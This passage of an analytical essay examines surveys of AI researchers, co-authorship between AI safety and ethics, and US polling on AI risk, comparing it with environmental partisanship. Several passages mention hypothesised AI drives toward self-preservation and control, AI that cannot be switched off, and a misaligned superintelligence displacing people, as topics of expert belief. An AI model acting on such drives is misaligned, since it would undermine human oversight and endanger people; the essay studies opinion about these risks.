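O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of these, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which is close to LeCun's view. But 77 percent prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and most researchers concerned about AI risk would agree. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of them held both views. In another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group saw both high risks and high benefits,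 and was about twice the size of the group that was simply positive.

### Unfamiliar arguments and familiar names

Field's results suggest a simpler explanation for some skepticism: many experts have never studied the argument they reject. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, or knew only the name. Only 21 percent said they knew it fairly well or better. Of that group, 29 percent thought future AI will be a tool without goals, compared with 41 percent of the other experts. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term, 15 percent thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

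People who reject an argument they have never heard haven't considered it fairly, but they aren't necessarily rejecting it out of group loyalty. Some may know only the film version, in which a machine becomes conscious and decides to exterminate humanity, so a concerned researcher who explained instrumental convergence would be telling them something new. This is one of the better reasons to answer LeCun's point about dominance in front of machine learning researchers, and to use the reply to explain the argument rather than to give a probability of doom.

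However, familiarity may result from concern, since someone who already worries about AI will read more about it and pick up the vocabulary. The vocabulary is also specific to one community, so testing whether researchers know it partly tests whether they belong to that community. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship that he also took part in, and they presumably knew the terms.

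By a rough calculation, about 26 experts knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them (15 percent) thought people could always switch AI off. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term well, removing them raises the 15 percent to about 21 percent. That is still only half of 41 percent, but with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

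Some experts also accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term well. Half agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well. About two in five were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, but that doesn't mean they were unqualified. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated. After eight weeks, the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration could list most of the concerned side's arguments but had barely changed their views, which is a further reason to doubt that explanation alone will change views much.

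Field's reading task randomly assigned who read a warning, which avoids the problem of cause and effect. But it was too small to settle whether explanation works, and an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test. Still, if the experts had treated the warnings as attacks from a rival group, some might have become more dismissive, but the average view moved slightly toward concern.

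The task offers only a hint about cue-taking. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. His name may have helped, since he wrote a leading AI textbook, but his text was also calmer than Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario. Separating the two explanations would require giving people the same passage under different names, as Cohen did with welfare policies and political parties. None of these surveys did that. Field prints four complaints about the readings. Three concern missing evidence or naive extrapolation, and in the other a reader accuses the United States of copying Europe's restrictions on AI, so most of these readers were at least willing to say what was wrong with the argument.

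### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers who keep quiet because they assume nobody shares their doubts may be misjudging their colleagues. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether they agreed with about 30 statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5 percent of those eligible.

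The researchers misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. They expected 47 percent to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Anyone who kept quiet about doubting this would have been avoiding disagreement with a small minority. People who said they were completely confident in their predictions made slightly larger errors, on average, than people who were only slightly confident.

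Respondents also underestimated how critical their peers were of the field. Two thirds thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may not voice this view in public, or that people may see those who do as unrepresentative. This is the closest result in these surveys to evidence of hidden dissent, but it concerns the quality of papers, not AI risk.

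In 2022, 58 percent of the researchers agreed that understanding the possible benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority, and their predictions of each other's answers were similarly divided. They knew the subject was controversial, so a researcher with either view could expect many colleagues to share it. That counts against a strong taboo at the time, though nobody asked respondents whether they had ever concealed a view. Still, Bristow and colleagues chose not to name the people who helped them, which is a more direct sign that speaking openly has negative consequences.

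Thirty-six percent of the NLP researchers surveyed thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46 percent among women and 53 percent among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority. Michael and colleagues suggest that technology's existing harms to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about its future. If they are right, worrying about present harms can lead people to worry about catastrophe too, which doesn't fit the idea that the two concerns belong to rival camps.

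Three quarters of the respondents followed their field on Twitter, and Michael and colleagues think social media amplifies already prominent or controversial voices. A loud public quarrel between LeCun and Yudkowsky could make researchers think their colleagues are more divided than they are. An ordinary researcher who publicly expresses a mixed view might correct that impression better than another famous opponent would.

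Newer surveys give two very different impressions of what researchers think about AI risk. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk, well behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation. Adding answers about alignment, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12 percent. But in a 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares borrowed a question, AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment averaged 16.2 percent, with a median of 5 percent.

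The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. The 3 percent figure means that extinction is rarely researchers' main concern. The other 97 percent don't necessarily agree with LeCun that the chance is close to zero.

Each survey also looks partisan to people on the other side. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the organization that ran the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk and treated researchers as if they could see the future. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because many took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective.

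If many skeptics reacted like Dietterich, the survey would exaggerate concern. For example, if a third of researchers were concerned and the rest were half as likely to respond, half of the responses would come from concerned researchers. The organizers explain in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they compared respondents with many nonrespondents, using whatever demographic details they could find. That check was worthwhile, but two researchers of the same age and nationality can hold opposite views on extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues have the same problem, since they got usable responses from about 4 percent of the people they invited. One refusal is slight evidence of tribalism, but if researchers increasingly choose surveys by who runs them, it will become harder to measure whether the field is dividing.

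### Who writes papers with whom

Unlike surveys, co-authorship records don't depend on anyone agreeing to answer questions. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used them to study the division between AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They built a network of researchers with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

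The main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two researchers from the same group. It was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining one of each. The overall figure is higher than either group's because a link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but is counted only once in the total. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about 51 of every 100 links would have joined members of the same group.

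That is a lot of sorting, but the calculation doesn't allow for links to a third kind of researcher. By Roytburg and Miller's count, 51 percent of the people in the network had a mixed record across safety and ethics. They seem to have either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each to one side. If they left them out, the 83 percent describes only the more specialized half of the field.

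Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the groups are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

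They compared this with a network that had the same links but randomly assigned safety and ethics labels. The top 1 percent still sat on 52.9 percent of the shortest chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people connect everyone else, as in science generally, and only about five points come from the division between safety and ethics. The share of safety and ethics researchers who could reach each other through five links or fewer is more telling. It was 16.9 percent, about a fifth lower than the 21.5 percent found with random labels, so the groups are harder to connect than chance would predict.

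None of this directly measures the dispute between concerned researchers and skeptics. Someone who studies how image classifiers fail on unusual photographs may count as a safety researcher while agreeing with LeCun about extinction. Mitchell worries about people trusting AI too much, a common subject in AI ethics, but many people who fear a takeover share that worry. People also write papers with those who share their training, so a lack of co-authorship doesn't imply hostility. Cardiologists rarely publish with dermatologists, for example. A better test would check whether researchers who have taken opposing public positions on extinction stopped writing together on ordinary machine learning. Such collaborations did exist, since LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a well-known overview of deep learning together in 2015.

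AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. One of them read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and up to three kinds of solution from lists covering both fields. Both fields study systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of training data and deliberate misuse, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone responsible after an AI system fails, while safety researchers want to stop it from failing.

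Safety and ethics papers have also grown more alike in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved toward the language of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar. They also analyzed only titles and abstracts, which show what researchers study but not what they think of each other.

So the two fields overlap in the problems they study but seldom share authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. This pattern could come from hostility, or just from having separate conferences and departments.

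Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think hostility does affect how the fields deal with each other. They distinguish open confrontation, refusing to engage, coexisting without real contact, and "critical bridging", in which people map their disagreements and work together where they can. They think careful confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but that hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media harden divisions, put off newcomers and crowd out mixed or uncertain positions. They did not measure these effects, but their concern about newcomers is relevant to public arguments with skeptics, because a graduate student who sees mostly insults may decide to work on something else.

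### The reasons that opponents give

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where opponents' stated arguments about AI risk diverge. If the issue were purely tribal, they would diverge mostly over values or whom to trust. The researchers used language models to analyze nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that often covers AI, from 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into claims about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, including claims the guest left unstated. The researchers then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs.

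For each contradictory pair, the models picked out the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the pair settled everything else:

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed mostly about what AI will do and about cause and effect, and less than expected about values or the current state of the technology. The few remaining disagreements were about definitions.

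One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved systems could repair the damage if one went wrong. LeCun also argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. A reply to LeCun could address any of these substantive questions, and onlookers could follow the argument without first deciding which man they like.

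Koçak and colleagues also found dozens of different causal stories among the guests on each side. Only 12 speakers used the most common pessimistic one, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people.

This evidence counts against a purely tribal reading, but it can't rule out loyalty as a motive. Koçak and colleagues stress that they analyzed the reasons people give for a view, which may differ from their reasons for holding it. Someone who adopted a position because friends held it could still defend it for three hours with forecasts and causal claims. The method has no category for loyalty or distrust, so it would probably classify such a person under "causes". One host also chose the guests, who include entrepreneurs as well as researchers, and a long friendly conversation brings out better reasoning than a quarrel on social media.

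The method can detect disputes about values. In arguments about AI companions, it found more disagreement about values and about what counts as a real relationship, although there were too few arguments to be sure of the difference. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes over forecasts and causes could still turn into conflicts of identity and value. Their recordings cover eight years, but their analysis of disagreements pools all the years. Comparing early episodes with late ones might show whether this change has started.

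## Public opinion and the comparison with environmental politics

Koçak and colleagues worry that arguments about facts could turn into conflicts of identity, and environmental politics is a well-known precedent. At the end of the 1980s, American Republicans and Democrats were about equally keen to protect the environment, but it is now one of the subjects that divide them most. People often warn that AI risk will go the same way, with one party taking up the concern and the other dismissing it. How much this should deter someone from answering LeCun depends on what made the environment partisan, and on whether scientists' quarrels with skeptics contributed much to that.

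### How American environmentalism became partisan

Jeffrey Heninger, who has written a history of the partisan split over the environment, thinks it was avoidable. In AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he supports this by comparing the United States with its own past and with other countries. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. That gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. On similar Gallup questions, the gap was 15 points in 1997 and over 50 in 2021. When Pew surveyed 17 advanced economies in 2021, seven had no significant gap between left and right, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea are about as partisan as the United States in general, but not on the environment.

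A belief in small government does not explain the change either, because Republicans already held it under Ronald Reagan. He praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a "monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously.

Heninger blames two alliances. In the 1980s Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups took up climate change later in the decade. They and the climate scientists grew close to Democrats like Gore but didn't seriously look for a rising Republican to work with too. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight climate policy. They allied with conservative think tanks, which hired skeptical scientists. This alliance formed slowly. Until about 1996 most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate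 change, and Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won some of them over.

He also blames two badly designed policies. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy rather than carbon, then granted industries so many exemptions that the tax lost much of its purpose. The proposal failed, and opposing it helped Republicans take the House of Representatives in 1994. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that put limits only on rich countries. Gore, then vice president, flew to Kyoto to rescue negotiations over such a treaty, and Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

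The publicity around Kyoto was the closest thing in this history to a national debate. Surveys before and after it found no overall change in support for action on climate change, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it. As with the Munk Debate, the overall figure did not show that opinion had shifted in both directions.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, posted on LessWrong, criticizes Heninger's report, which the reviewer would have rejected if it had been a conference paper. Heninger argues mainly by ruling out other explanations, and the reviewer found little support for his claim that Republicans and conservative think tanks were still receptive in the early 1990s. The reviewer suggested that a split may have been inevitable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable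 interests and were both strong enough to win major political backing. In this account, they clashed in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would cost the companies a lot of money.

Heninger had answered a related objection in the comments on *Environmentalism in the United States is unusually partisan*, the LessWrong copy of his post. He accepted that comparing countries and decades is not the same as knowing what would have happened otherwise, but thought it helped. The comparison shows that people in a country can worry about the climate without splitting by party. It is much weaker evidence that American environmentalists could have avoided the split by choosing different allies, since companies and politicians were making choices too.

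### Whether voters followed contrarian scientists or politicians

Scientists who argued with contrarians hardly feature in either account. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested more directly what moved Republican voters. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014, and used software to track how often the news carried messages from each party's politicians. Skepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic politicians became more prominent in climate coverage. They then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorsing climate science reported more skeptical views. These Republicans were taking cues in reverse, moving away from a position when they learned that their opponents held it.

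Contrarian scientists got much less news coverage than politicians. In the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, Merkley and Stecula report that people who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014, and that contrarian scientists appeared less often while the parties were moving apart. Democratic politicians at times appeared in more than half of the stories, nearly always calling for action. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, Gore was in more than half of Fox News Channel's climate stories, and about 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. Merkley and Stecula conclude that the effect of politicians and parties "dwarfed" that of the contrarians and the industry groups behind them.

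Their news sample may understate the contrarians' reach, because Petersen and colleagues found them much more visible outside the mainstream press. But other evidence also points to politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change but did not predict their doubts about evolution. General distrust of science would not produce that difference.

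Merkley and Stecula's figures also allow a rough test of whether arguments between experts divide the parties. A contrarian expert contested only 17 percent of the climate articles that featured an expert, compared with roughly 40 percent for genetically modified food and nuclear energy. If such arguments were the main cause of partisan division, modified food should have become more partisan than climate change. Instead, Merkley and Stecula cite it as a subject that politicians could still make partisan if they started passing laws about it. Three subjects are too few to prove much, and they differ in many other ways.

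If AI follows the same pattern, arguing with skeptics would cause only a small share of any split between the parties. Nobody can quantify that share, and one reason it might be larger than it was for climate change is that skeptics can influence politicians, who then influence everyone else. Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry's campaign may have affected Republican officeholders even though it barely reached voters. A senator who hears LeCun call extinction science fiction could repeat the claim to millions of people, but that seems a better reason to make sure senators also hear a reply than to avoid replying to him.

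The other reason is that scientists and executives have led the public argument about AI, so their quarrels probably take up more of the coverage than climate scientists' did. This was already changing in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected it because he wants America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Sanders and Trump have party followings, unlike LeCun and Bengio. Judging by the climate evidence, concerned researchers who fear a partisan split have more reason to think about which politicians speak for them than about whether to answer Ng.

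### What American voters think about AI

In mid-2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally uneasy about AI. In a June survey of 5,023 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew has asked this question since 2021. Concern among Democrats rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Among Republicans it fell by nine points after 2023, which implies that it was about 59 percent that year.

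The near tie may therefore be less reassuring than it looks, because one party was becoming more worried and the other less, and 2025 may be when their levels of worry crossed. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 and found that 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. The rise was 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals.

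Earlier polls on catastrophe also found similar views in both parties. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a cautious approach, commissioned a survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A year later, in a poll of 1,040 people reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 percent of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording may have inflated these totals, since it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen, and the second poll's question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. But that doesn't obviously explain why the two parties matched.

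The newest figures on extinction risk come from a poll conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online, and the published results group them as left or right by their 2024 presidential vote. The Blaze reports that 17 percent of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 percent of the left saw a "significant" risk, compared with 17 percent of the right, and about equal shares saw a "moderate" one.

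Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI or the dangers of regulating it. YouGov (2026) asked about pace in a poll for the *Economist* in early summer. The Associated Press and the research center NORC also asked about it in a September poll, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to regulate AI companies lightly or to regulate them strictly and perhaps let a country like China take the lead.

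| What people said | When | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Light regulation is the bigger risk | March 2026 | 42% | 48% | −6 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | About three-quarters | About half | Over 20 |
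| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI development should pause | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |

Respondents in the first and fourth rows answered different questions, so comparing the two rows doesn't show that the parties split over AI in 15 months. A Republican can dislike chatbots in daily life and still think progress toward new medicines is too slow.

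The two questions about pace are nearly the same, but the partisan gap is 5 points in one poll and more than 20 in the other. The national totals hardly differ, at 65 percent in YouGov's poll and 64 percent in AP-NORC's. Republican opinion may have shifted over the summer to follow Trump's opposition to a slowdown, as the climate research would predict. Or the difference may come from how the pollsters recruited respondents, how they worded the answer choices, and whether they counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, as Pew does.

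Separating these explanations requires asking the same question again in the same way. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has a suitable series. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, by party, how about 1,300 adults answered its questions in February and March and again in June and July. Both rounds ended before September, so they could serve as the baseline for a third.

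### Why policy divides voters more than fear

In the Politico poll, the parties differ by 11 points on whether AI poses at least a moderate risk and by 14 on a pause. Chance could easily produce a three-point difference between the two gaps in a poll of that size, and most of the disagreement about a pause may reflect the disagreement about risk. If only people who see at least a moderate risk want a pause, then on the left 58 of the 72 percent who see that risk want one, or about four in five. At the same rate, support on the right would be 49 percent rather than 44. By this rough calculation, nine points of the gap on a pause come from differences in perceived risk and five from differences in what people want done about it.

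A plausible explanation for those five points, if they are real, is that people can say AI is dangerous without giving anything up, while a pause has to be weighed against other things they want. Politico's own account, quoted in Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, is that many people recognize serious risks but also want to stay ahead of China, especially Trump's voters. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to stress competition with China and economic growth, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment.

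Questions about regulation are also partly about who would regulate. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, 54 percent compared with a third.

Democrats and Republicans agree on some AI policies. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most people in both parties. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent say the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the Napolitan poll, Republicans were a little more worried than Democrats about light regulation,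 even though the question mentioned China. A pause seems to divide people more than regulation in general.

Voters do not yet favor either party on AI policy. In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on the issue, while Democrats had a 14-point advantage on environmental policy. In this respect, public opinion on AI looks more like opinion on the environment in the 1980s than it does today.

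### Whether partisanship can be avoided

Heninger thinks other movements can stay bipartisan if they cultivate allies in both parties from the start, stay out of unrelated disputes and avoid proposing flawed laws that give opponents something to campaign against. His LessWrong reviewer would expect this to fail once regulation seriously threatened a powerful industry's profits. AI companies are powerful, but Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for a slower pace in September 2026, so the industry's interests are less uniform than those of the oil companies. That could change if a government tried to enforce a slowdown.

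Merkley and Stecula take a position between these two. They write in a Breakthrough Institute essay that there is often a trade-off between making an issue prominent and keeping it out of party politics, because politicians take opposite sides on whatever people are talking about. Some problems need laws, so their advocates can't avoid publicity. But partisan positions can change. When Republican leaders who had dismissed COVID-19 changed course, many of their voters followed, though the parties later diverged again.

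One recommendation is to use messengers whom the other side trusts, especially converts. Mark Lynas campaigned against genetically modified food before he changed his mind. In a 2019 study, people who saw his old argument followed by his new one became more favorable to modified food than people who saw only the scientific case. Bengio, who in 2019 thought dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow", could tell a similar story to machine learning researchers.

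The reviewer also questions whether the benefits of avoiding partisanship outweigh the drawbacks. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action on climate change, and he came very close to winning the presidency in 2000. If so, tying the cause to one politician was a reasonable gamble that happened to fail.

Another objection is that people who fear looking partisan create false balance. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that journalists helped contrarians mislead the public by insisting on balanced coverage. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, its committees also began inviting similar numbers of climate scientists and skeptics to testify. Merkley and Stecula think critics exaggerate how common false balance was in the press. By Merkley and Stecula's count, only 8 percent of articles treated doubts about the science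 as equal to the consensus or rejected the science outright.

AI researchers are divided, so giving LeCun and Bengio equal time is not obviously false balance. The false balance objection applies better to what concerned researchers say about their own views. If a researcher privately puts the risk at 20 percent but tells a legislator only that "experts disagree" to avoid seeming like an activist, they leave out the estimate the legislator most needed to know.

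### Why researchers may not behave like voters

A poll of 2,000 American adults probably includes a couple of machine learning researchers at most, so none of these figures describes researchers. They may also rely less on party cues than voters do. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) attributes voters' reliance on these cues largely to the gap between what scientists understand and what the public can judge, and researchers can judge more of the argument about AI for themselves. That may not protect them, though, since Tesler found that the conservatives who followed the news most closely were the most affected by what politicians said.

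Researchers also take their cues from different people than voters do. On climate change, politicians influenced voters far more than scientists did. But undecided researchers have no party leader to follow on AI, and they are likely to care more about what LeCun, Hinton and Bengio think than about what Sanders or Trump thinks. A bitter public quarrel between laureates might affect them the way Gore's documentary affected Republicans. The climate research is therefore good evidence that arguing with skeptics won't polarize voters much, but it gives hardly any reason to expect the same of researchers.

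Many AI researchers also live outside the United States, in countries such as France and South Korea where the environment never became a party issue. American politics could still influence them through their employers or conferences, but a graduate student in Seoul has little reason to treat a colleague's view on the risk of extinction from AI as a sign of how that colleague votes.
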